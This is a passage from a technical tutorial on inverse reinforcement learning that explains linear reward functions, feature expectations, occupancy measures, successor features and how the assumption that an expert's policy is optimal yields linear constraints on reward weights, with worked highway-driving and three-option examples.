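# Linear rewards and feature expectations in inverse reinforcement learning

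## What inverse reinforcement learning asks and why the reward is written as a weighted sum

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for better situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, someone who is good at a task performs it, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list applications including teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

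Most classical methods assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the situation that the researcher picks in advance. This assumption determines which preferences a learner can attribute to a person, and most of the field's early mathematics depends on it.

### Driving as a Markov decision process

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same setting as reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process (MDP), which models someone making a sequence of decisions in a partly random world. Highway driving is one example, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a small simulator of it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic on a three-lane road.

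An MDP has six parts:

- The states are the possible situations. In the simulator, a state records which lane the car is in and how far away the nearest car in that lane is.
- The actions are the choices open to the driver. There are five here: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or leave the road and drive alongside it on the left or the right.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. ("Markov" means that nothing earlier matters once the present state is known.)
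- The start distribution gives the chance of beginning in each state.
- The reward R(s) is a number for each state s. Some versions attach it to a state and an action together, R(s, a), and the theory barely changes.
- The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

A policy, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Stay in the right lane, and pull off the road if a car is close ahead" is a policy. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

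V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the car passes through, and E is the average over the random start, the random traffic and any randomness in the policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Once all six parts are specified, finding an optimal policy is a computation, though often a large one.

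### Behaviour in, reward out

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an MDP whose reward has been removed, called an "MDP without reward". A program, the learner, observes an expert, who in the driving example is a person. The learner receives either the expert's whole policy or, far more often, a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. In the driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of several styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The learner must then find a reward function that best explains the policy or the trajectories.

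Behaviour cloning, in which the learner copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward, works tolerably well when the learner meets the same states as the expert. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy has learned to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the expert never reached. A robot that has inferred a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Arora and Doshi point out that a policy may also become useless when the environment changes, for example if the car's response to the steering becomes a little noisier, while the driver's preferences stay the same.

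Observed behaviour is not enough to determine the reward. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. The same is true of any constant reward c, because every policy then has value c/(1 − γ). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early and influential treatment of the problem, Ng and Russell (2000) found that in every version of the problem they studied, a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, and many of those rewards are useless as explanations.

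So it is not enough to look for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. The learner also needs a restriction on which rewards are candidates, and a rule for choosing among the candidates that fit. Writing the reward as a weighted sum provides the restriction but not the rule. It still allows the zero reward, because all the weights can be zero.

### Features and weights

A feature map, φ, turns each state into a list of k numbers, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)). The linear assumption is that for some list of k weights, w = (w₁, …, wₖ),

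R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The learner knows φ but not w. The expert's true weights are written w\*. Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the true weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. If the reward also depends on the action, φ(s) becomes φ(s, a) and the rest is unchanged.

Their driving experiment had 15 features. Five of them indicate the car's position (off the road to the left, left lane, middle lane, right lane, off the road to the right), each equal to 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. The other ten indicate the distance to the nearest car in the lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2, and distance zero means a collision. One of the demonstrated styles, "nice", put avoiding collisions first and then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle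 to the left, and any lane to the verge. For the policy selected to imitate it, the weights included these:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collision | −0.0767 |
| Off the road, left | −0.0439 |
| Left lane | 0.0077 |
| Middle lane | 0.0078 |
| Right lane | 0.0318 |
| Off the road, right | −0.0035 |

If we ignore the nine other distance features, whose weights the paper does not print, adding the weights gives a collision in the right lane a reward of 0.0318 − 0.0767 = −0.0449. Driving on the right-hand verge has reward −0.0035, so a driver with these weights would rather leave the road than hit someone. This preference and the order of the lanes both match the demonstrated style, though the middle lane beats the left by only 0.0001. But these numbers are not reliable evidence, because the theory behind the experiment guarantees nothing about the individual weights.

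### How much the assumption rules out

How much the linear assumption restricts the reward depends on the features. At one extreme, every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 at every other. If each feature's weight is the reward at its pair, the weighted sum equals the reward function exactly, because at any given pair only that pair's feature is nonzero. This works for any reward on a finite MDP, so with these features the assumption doesn't exclude any reward function.

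At the other extreme, suppose a researcher describes driving with only three features: whether the car is in a collision, whether it is off the road, and whether it is in the right lane. Driving without a collision in the left lane or the middle lane then gives the same feature list, (0, 0, 0). Two states with identical features must get identical rewards, in this case zero whatever the weights, so the learner could never conclude from demonstrations that the driver prefers the middle lane.

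The choice of features can greatly change the number of unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng also ran experiments on a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, where one feature per state-action pair would have required 65,536 weights. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and used one feature per region, which reduced the number of weights to 64 but ruled out every reward that varies within a region.

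The reward must be linear in the features, but the features can be any functions of the state, so the reward need not be linear in the state itself. If the only distance feature were the raw gap to the car ahead, the reward would have to rise or fall steadily with the gap. The driving simulator instead splits the gap into ten indicators, so each range of distances gets its own weight. The reward can then be very low at zero, highest at a moderate gap, and lower again at a long one. The formula is still w·φ(s), because the nonlinearity is all in φ, which the researcher designs by hand.

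Abbeel and Ng call the assumption "fairly unrestrictive" when the set of features is rich enough, which is correct as a statement about which rewards the formula can express. But a very rich set makes the assumption much less useful. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, nothing links the reward for one pair to the reward for another, and the learner faces the original problem in different notation. The assumption helps only when the features are few, and then choosing the right ones matters a great deal.

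### Why researchers accept it

The first reason for writing the reward as a weighted sum is that people can often name what matters in a task without being able to say how much each thing matters relative to the others. For driving, most people could produce something like Abbeel and Ng's list: a safe following distance, staying clear of the kerb and well away from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. But they could not say how many lane changes are worth one metre of following distance. Abbeel and Ng could drive well, but did not believe they could write down a reward function for doing so. In practice, engineers adjusted the numbers by hand until the behaviour looked right. With a linear reward, the researcher chooses the features and uses demonstrations to infer their weights.

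There are also far fewer unknowns to estimate. The driving task had 15 weights, and the helicopter work that Arora and Doshi describe used 24 features. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations sufficient for a given accuracy grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

Generalisation follows from the same economy. A weight estimated where the expert went applies wherever the feature can be computed. The grid experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. Abbeel and Ng placed rewards at random in a few of the 64 regions, let an optimal expert loose on the grid, and compared their method with simpler ones. One rival repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations to come near the expert's performance. Two others used the same 64 regions to simplify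 the policy instead of the reward, with a single rule for choosing actions throughout each region, and they never reached the expert's level at all. (The best direction to move can differ between cells of one region, even when the reward does not.)

This is good evidence that a compact reward can be easier to learn than a policy. It doesn't show what happens when the features are badly chosen, because the experimenters built the true reward from the same features they gave the learner. Outside such tests, nobody can check whether the true reward is built from the chosen features. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their survey, Arora and Doshi (2018) list the dependence on well-chosen features among the field's main challenges. The features have to cover every facet of the expert's true reward and also tell those facets apart.

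A linear reward is also mathematically convenient because it makes a policy's value the dot product of the weights and the policy's expected feature totals. Nearly every algorithm in the classical literature starts from this identity.

### From approximation to hypothesis

The weighted sum was first used in inverse reinforcement learning for convenience. Ng and Russell began with finite state spaces, where the reward can be a table with one entry per state. They used a linear form for state spaces that may be infinite, since a table can't list infinitely many states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to their work, explains that the linear form also replaced the table when the learner had only sampled trajectories. Used this way, the weighted sum is an approximation, and the expert's actual reward need not be linear.

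Four years later, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert is trying to maximise a "true" reward, though not necessarily succeeding, and that this reward equals w\*·φ(s) for features the learner already has. Their main guarantees hold under that assumption, which is stronger than Ng and Russell needed and could be false.

The assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features is still in use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of courses at Stanford University, begins its technical account of IRL with this assumption about the true reward and derives three families of algorithms from it. Rewards can take other forms, such as neural networks, but a student learning IRL in 2026 may well still encounter the weighted sum first.

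### Recovering the reward and matching the expert

An IRL method can try to recover the expert's reward function, or it can try to produce a policy that does about as well as the expert under that reward, whether or not it recovers the reward. The second aim is called apprenticeship learning.

Matching the expert's performance is easier than recovering the true reward. Halving all of the expert's weights leaves exactly the same policies optimal, so one cannot infer the scale of w\* from an optimal driver's behaviour, but a learner that has the scale wrong drives just as well. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never find the true reward and that their guarantee concerns performance only. Arora and Doshi recommend an error measure that is also based on performance, the difference between the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Two different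 policies can have a gap of zero if both are optimal. Computing the gap requires knowing the true reward, so the measure is limited to experiments where the experimenter has set that reward.

The right aim depends on what the result is for. Ng and Russell considered two uses, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. For the first, matching the expert is enough as long as the learner works in the same conditions as the demonstration. However, if the expert demonstrates on an empty highway, no policy can cause a collision, so every weight on collisions fits the recordings equally well. A learner whose collision weight is zero will match the expert perfectly until it encounters traffic.

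## Feature expectations and the value of a policy

When the reward is a weighted sum of k features, the value of a policy is a weighted sum of its k feature expectations, with the same weights. Each feature expectation is how much of that feature the policy is expected to collect over time. Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under any choice of weights, so a learner may be able to do as well as an expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, even if it never learns the expert's weights.

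### Deriving the dot product

The derivation starts from the definition of value and takes three steps:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

= E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ]

= E[ w·( φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ) ]

= w·E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The second line substitutes w·φ(s) for R(s). The third takes w outside the sum, because the weights are the same at every step. The fourth uses linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages and that a constant factor can move outside an average. This holds even when the quantities depend on one another, as successive states do. It also holds for this infinite sum, which converges because features between 0 and 1 keep each component of the term for step t to at most γᵗ, and so each component of the total to at most 1/(1 − γ).

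Abbeel and Ng call the remaining average the feature expectations of the policy, μ(π), so that

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] and V(π) = w·μ(π).

The derivation uses the linear assumption only in the second line, but every later step depends on it. If the reward were the square of w·φ(s), for example, w could not be moved out of the average as it is here, and the value would depend on more than the k feature totals.

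Each component of μ(π) is the value that π would have if the reward were that feature alone. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) calls the features "basis reward functions" and the components of μ(π) "basis values". The derivation barely changes for features of state-action pairs or for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives it for both.

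### An example with three options

A very small MDP is enough to check all this by hand. The agent begins in a start state with features (0, 0). It chooses to go to A, B or C, arrives there on the next step and stays for ever. The discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the features are

φ(A) = (1, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1), φ(C) = (0.6, 0.6).

So A offers only the first feature, B only the second, and C a bit over half of each. An agent that goes to A collects nothing at step 0 and (1, 0) at every later step. The discounted number of later steps is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which gives

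μ_A = (9, 0), μ_B = (0, 9), μ_C = (5.4, 5.4).

These three vectors do not involve w. Feature expectations depend on the policy, the transition probabilities, the start distribution, the discount factor and the features, and a change in any of those can change them. A change in the weights cannot. A learner that wants to try out a new candidate reward on a policy it has already analysed needs one dot product:

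| Weights | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 6.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

(The *best* policy does depend on the weights, and here it switches from A to C as they even out. What stays fixed is the vector belonging to each policy.)

Inverse reinforcement learning involves comparing policies under many candidate rewards. Without the dot product, each comparison would require working out a policy's long-run consequences again.

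### Averaging over trajectories

In a realistic problem nobody can read μ(π) off by inspection. For the expert, the natural estimate is an average over the recorded trajectories. Given m trajectories, Abbeel and Ng add up the discounted features along each one and take the mean:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of trajectory i. This requires no knowledge of the expert's policy or of the transition probabilities.

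There are two sources of error. One is chance, since the expert may have met unusual traffic on the day, and more demonstrations reduce it at a rate that belongs with the algorithms. The other comes from recordings being finite while the sum in μ is not. Cutting a trajectory off after H steps discards at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ) from each component. To keep this below a tolerance ε, it is enough to record

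H = log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ

steps, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 that means 66 steps when γ = 0.9 and 917 when γ = 0.99. The truncation error always has the same sign when features are non-negative, because the missing terms could only have added to the total.

### Counting visits

When the transition probabilities are known, there is an exact route through the occupancy measure of the policy. This is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

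x(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ],

where the indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A visit at step 10 counts as γ¹⁰ of a visit, and the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). In the three-option example, an agent that goes to A makes one visit to the start state and 9 discounted visits to A, for a total of 10.

Some authors multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, explain the result as a probability distribution over where the process is at a random stopping time. If the process halts at each step with probability 1 − γ, the rescaled occupancy of a pair is the probability that the process halts there. For the agent in the example, this probability is 0.1 at the start and 0.9 at A.

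Feature expectations follow by multiplying each visit count by the features found at that pair:

μ(π) = Σ φ(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all pairs, or μ(π) = Φx,

where Φ is the matrix with one row per feature and one column per state-action pair. For the grid of 128 by 128 cells described earlier, with 65,536 pairs and 64 features, this is about four million multiplications, a trivial amount of work. In the extreme case of one indicator feature per pair, Φ is the identity matrix and the feature expectations *are* the occupancy measure. With fewer features, μ(π) is a compressed summary of x, and policies that visit quite different places can share it.

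To find x, one solves a set of linear equations that balance the visits to each state. Writing x(s) for the sum of x(s, a) over actions, D(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′,

x(s) = D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), with every x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Visits to s come either from starting there or from arriving one step after another visit, and arrivals are discounted by a factor of γ. For A in the example, this gives 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9). Syed and colleagues call these conditions the Bellman flow constraints. The constraints do not specify a particular policy, which is determined by how each x(s) is divided among the actions.

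### Successor features

One can also compute feature expectations backwards, from each situation to the one before it. Let ψ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature total when the agent starts in s, takes action a and follows π from then on. The total splits into what the agent collects now and what it collects later:

ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ ψ(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π chooses there. Averaging ψ over the start state and the first action gives μ(π). An agent already at A satisfies ψ = (1, 0) + 0.9ψ, so ψ = (10, 0), and one step earlier the total is (0, 0) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (9, 0), as before.

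The idea is older than inverse reinforcement learning. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by its likely successors, so that states count as similar if they lead to similar places. His "successor representation" gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state from the current one. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the visit counts with arbitrary features and named the result successor features. They observed that the recursion for ψ has the same form as the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for the value of a policy, with features in place of rewards. Any method for estimating the value of a policy can therefore estimate ψ, one feature at a time, from experience and without a model of the transition probabilities.

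Barreto and colleagues wanted a system that could handle a change of task, and they give the example of an animal that values food more on some days and water more on others. The features and the layout of the world stay the same while w changes. Once ψ is stored, a dot product gives the value of every old policy under the new weights, and the system must relearn ψ only if the dynamics change. The same property makes μ useful for inferring a reward, and Barreto and colleagues note the resemblance to the value functions in early inverse reinforcement learning. Later algorithms rely much more on successor features. For the linear theory, the main difference is that ψ covers every starting point, while μ averages over them.

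### Mixing policies

Suppose that an agent tosses a fair coin at the beginning, goes to A on heads and goes to B on tails. Half the time it collects (9, 0) and half the time (0, 9), so its feature expectations are (4.5, 4.5). In general, a mixed policy draws one of several policies at the start, with probabilities λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and follows it throughout. By linearity of expectation once more,

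μ(mixed) = λ₁μ(π₁) + λ₂μ(π₂) + …

The single draw is essential because tossing a new coin at every step usually gives different feature expectations. For example, suppose a single feature equals 1 in a room and 0 outside it, the agent can stay or leave for good at each step, and γ = 0.9. Always staying gives a feature expectation of 10, and leaving at once gives 1, for the step spent in the room before going. Tossing a coin once to choose between these policies gives 5.5. Tossing a coin at every step gives a feature expectation μ that satisfies μ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × μ, so μ is about 1.8. This is lower because the first tails ends the visit.

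Mixing policies mixes their feature expectations, so any weighted average of attainable vectors is also attainable. The set of attainable vectors is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the three-option example, the set is the filled triangle with corners (9, 0), (0, 9) and (5.4, 5.4).

In every finite MDP the set is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat faces and finitely many corners. The flow constraints are finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and no entry of x can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the occupancy measures that satisfy them form a polytope. Multiplying these measures by Φ gives the feature expectations, which therefore also form a polytope, usually in far fewer dimensions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) calls this the feature expectations polytope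 and describes it as the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies.

Deterministic policies suffice because the corners of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a short proof. Suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were the average of two different occupancy measures. Its entry is zero for any action the policy doesn't take in a given state, and two non-negative numbers average to zero only if both are zero. So the other two policies take the same actions as the deterministic one in every state they visit, and all three occupancy measures are equal, a contradiction. Conversely, each corner of a polytope is the unique maximizer of some linear function. A linear function of the occupancy measure is the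 value under some reward, and every reward on a finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

Not every deterministic policy remains a corner after Φ is applied. If φ(C) had been (0.5, 0.5), then μ_C would be (4.5, 4.5), halfway along the line from A to B. The policies that remain at corners are those whose feature expectations are uniquely optimal for some choice of weights. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) plots the attainable set from one cell of a three-by-three grid with two features. The set has five corners, each belonging to a policy that is optimal under a different reward. Finding an optimal policy for weights w means finding the point of the polytope furthest in the direction of w.

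The number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For the 128 by 128 grid this is 4 to the power 16,384, a number with almost ten thousand digits, so listing every policy is infeasible. But an algorithm can find the best corner of the polytope in any given direction by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It also never needs to combine more than k + 1 corners, because any point of the polytope is a weighted average of at most that many, by a theorem of Carathéodory that Abbeel and Ng invoke. For 64 features, this means at most 65 policies.

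Abbeel and Ng point out that an estimate from demonstrations may fall outside the polytope, in which case no policy attains it exactly. Sampling error can cause this, and so can truncation. If the recordings of an expert who goes to A stop after 66 steps, the estimate is about (8.99, 0). The components of every point in the triangle sum to at least 9, so this estimate lies just outside. The learner can then only look for the nearest attainable point.

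### Turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

A car with a mixed policy, which draws a driving style at the start of each journey, is harder to describe and inspect than a car with one rule for each situation. A designer may therefore reasonably prefer a *stationary* policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the present state. Syed and colleagues proved that every mixed policy has a stationary policy with the same value, which can be constructed from the mixed policy's occupancy measure.

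Their Theorem 2 connects the flow constraints to policies. Take any x that satisfies the constraints and define

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s),

the share of the visits to s on which the agent takes action a. The theorem states that x is then the occupancy measure of this π, and that every stationary policy arises from its own occupancy measure in this way. (In a state with no visits the fraction is 0/0, and any action probabilities will do, as *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) specifies for a closely related problem without discounting.)

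The proof is short. Combining the definition of π with the flow constraints gives

x(s, a) = π(a | s) · [ D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) ]

for every pair. The true occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equations, because it counts visits in just this way. And the equations have only one solution. If there were two, the sum of the absolute differences between them would have to be at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1 that sum must be zero. Syed and colleagues establish uniqueness through a standard condition on the matrix of the equations, which comes to the same thing.

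Theorem 3 follows. Let x₁, x₂, … be the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture. Their weighted average, x̂ = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …, also satisfies the flow constraints, because the constraints are linear and the λs add up to 1. By Theorem 2, the stationary policy π̂(a | s) = x̂(s, a)/x̂(s) has occupancy measure x̂. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)x̂(s, a) over all state-action pairs, which is the weighted average of the values in the mixture. Its feature expectations are Φx̂, so they also match the mixture's.

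In the room example, the policy of always staying makes 10 discounted visits to "in the room, stay", and the policy of leaving makes 1 visit to "in the room, leave". Choosing between the policies with equal probability at the start gives averages of 5 and 0.5. The equivalent stationary policy stays with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11. Its total discounted visits to the room, μ, satisfy μ = 1 + 0.9 × (10/11) × μ, so μ = 5.5, as required. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would give a probability of staying of 1/2, which is too low. The policy that stays accounts for most of the time spent in the room, so its choices need proportionally more weight.

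The mixed policy never leaves in half of its runs, while the stationary policy eventually leaves in almost every run. But both make the same average discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and the expected total reward depends only on those visits when rewards are added across steps with a fixed discount.

The conversion requires the occupancy measures of all the policies in the mixture, so it is straightforward in a small MDP with known transitions and much harder when the learner only has a simulator.

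### Why matching features is enough

Feature matching means finding a policy π whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, μ_E. Suppose that the distance is at most ε:

‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. Then for every weight vector w of length at most 1, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε:

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

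= |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The third line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the absolute value of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Abbeel and Ng bound the sum of the absolute weights by 1, and a vector's length is never more than that sum, so their true weights w\* have length at most 1. The learner does not need to know w\*, because the bound holds for every weight vector of length at most 1.

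The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about w. If w has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ(π) − μ_E, both inequalities become equalities. In the three-option example, suppose the expert goes to C and the learner tosses a coin between A and B. Their feature expectations differ by (0.9, 0.9), a distance of about 1.27. Under w = (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1 to within rounding, the expert's value is about 7.64 and the learner's is about 6.36, so the values differ by the full distance, up to rounding. Under w = (0.71, −0.71), both policies have value zero despite the mismatch. A learner that doesn't know the true weights therefore has to eliminate the difference in feature expectations in every direction the weights might point.

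Whether ε is small depends on the range of possible values, which grows with 1/(1 − γ). An ε of 0.1 is 1 per cent of the largest possible feature total when γ = 0.9, but 0.1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

The guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, whether or not the expert is optimal. The bound works in both directions, so a learner that closely matches a mediocre driver drives about as badly. Gleave and Toyer note that many weight vectors typically lead to policies with the expert's feature expectations, so a match does not identify the weights. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the chosen features, because the first line of the proof uses V = w·μ for both policies.

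Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment gives some idea of how close a match can be in practice. For the "nice" style, they report these feature expectations:

| Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Off the road, left | 0.0000 | 0.0004 |
| Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 |
| Middle lane | 0.2033 | 0.2287 |
| Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 |
| Off the road, right | 0.0658 | 0.0764 |

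The demonstration had 1,200 samples, and its figures are all whole multiples of 1/1,200 to within rounding, so they appear to be undiscounted shares of driving time. In that case, the same argument bounds the difference in average reward per step. The distance between the columns over these six features is about 0.05. With the weights that produced the learned policy, the six features contribute about 0.0214 per step for both drivers, although the learned policy spends less time in the left lane. If the reward depended only on being in the left lane, the difference would be about 0.04 per step.

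## How optimality of the demonstrated policy becomes linear constraints on the weights

A learner can match an expert's feature expectations whether the expert is good or bad at the task. If the learner also assumes that the expert's policy is optimal, the demonstrations become evidence about the weights w, because the expert's policy must have at least as high a value as every other policy. Each policy's value is the dot product of w and its feature expectations, so each comparison between the expert's policy and another gives a linear inequality in w.

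### One half-space for each rival policy

Optimality of the expert's policy means that

V(π_E) ≥ V(π) for every policy π.

Substituting V(π) = w·μ(π) on both sides and collecting the terms gives

w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

For a single rival π, the weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary passes through the origin at right angles to μ_E − μ(π). The feasible weights satisfy all the inequalities, so they are the intersection of the half-spaces.

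This intersection is a convex cone. It is a cone because multiplying an inequality by a positive number leaves it true, so every positive multiple of a feasible w is feasible. It is convex because any weighted average of two feasible vectors satisfies the same inequalities.

In the three-option example, the feature expectations are (9, 0) for A, (0, 9) for B and (5.4, 5.4) for C. Suppose the expert chooses C. The two rivals give

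w·(μ_C − μ_A) = −3.6w₁ + 5.4w₂ ≥ 0, so w₂ ≥ (2/3)w₁,

w·(μ_C − μ_B) = 5.4w₁ − 3.6w₂ ≥ 0, so w₁ ≥ (2/3)w₂.

Together these give w₂ ≥ (4/9)w₂, so w₂ cannot be negative, and by the same argument neither can w₁. If either is zero, so is the other. Every nonzero feasible weight vector therefore has two positive weights, with w₁/w₂ between 2/3 and 3/2, which means the expert values both features and neither more than 1.5 times as much as the other.

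On a plot of w₁ against w₂, these weights form a wedge about 23 degrees wide. The wedges for A and B are each about 169 degrees wide, so an expert who picks the compromise option C reveals much more about the weights than one who picks an extreme. The wedge for A, for example, includes both (1, 0), for an expert who likes the first feature and ignores the second, and (0, −1), for an expert who ignores the first feature and dislikes the second. The three wedges fill the plane because every weight vector makes at least one of the options optimal.

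### From rival policies to rival actions

The constraint w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0 must hold for every policy π, including the infinitely many that choose actions at random, but the learner only has to check it for deterministic policies. The feature expectations of any policy are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, so if the constraint holds for each deterministic policy in the average, it also holds for the original policy.

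That still leaves up to |A|^|S| policies to compare against, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, usually far too many to check one by one.

A much shorter list is enough if the learner knows the expert's whole policy π, including its choices in states the expert never visits. The learner compares π only with one-step deviations, in which the agent takes some other action a in state s and then goes back to following π. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected feature totals of exactly this behaviour, so the inequalities are

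w·( ψ(s, π(s)) − ψ(s, a) ) ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a.

There are |S|(|A| − 1) of them, or 49,152 for the 128 by 128 grid.

Suppose that no one-step deviation from π raises the value from any state. Then a two-step deviation cannot raise it either, because the agent would do at least as well by returning to π at the second step, which leaves only a one-step deviation. The same argument covers deviations of any finite length. A policy that deviates forever is no better, because its rewards after a large number of steps have almost no discounted value. So checking one-step deviations is enough to show that no policy beats π from any state.

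Ng and Russell put the one-step test into matrix form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for rewards that depend only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the expert's action in every state is a₁. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probabilities of each next state after action a. Let R be the vector of rewards, and V the vector of values of the expert's policy from each state. Then

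V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix and the inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Taking action a once in state s and then following the expert is worth R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_aV for s. R(s) and γ are the same for every action, so they drop out of the comparison, a step that Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every entry, for every other action a. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

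(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Nothing so far involves features. With a linear reward, R = Φᵀw, where Φ has one column for each state and its transpose Φᵀ has one row for each state. The condition becomes

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹Φᵀw ≥ 0.

Each row of (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹Φᵀ contains the expert's feature expectations from one starting state, so each row of the full condition is the one-step inequality for one state, divided by γ. In the three-option example, an agent that stays at C forever collects (6, 6), and one that stays at A forever collects (10, 0). The row for the start state is therefore 6w₁ + 6w₂ ≥ 10w₁, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ (2/3)w₁, as before. In the other states all actions have the same effect, so the inequality is 0 ≥ 0.

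According to The Gradient, the theorem matters because it lets linear programming search efficiently for a reward that satisfies it. Linear programming optimizes a linear objective subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities do not determine the objective, and the rules for picking one w from the cone differ mainly in which objective they use.

### States the expert never reaches

The two lists of inequalities can define different cones. Comparing V(π_E) with V(π) from the start distribution tests the expert's actions only in states that the expert reaches. The per-state version also tests the expert's actions in all other states.

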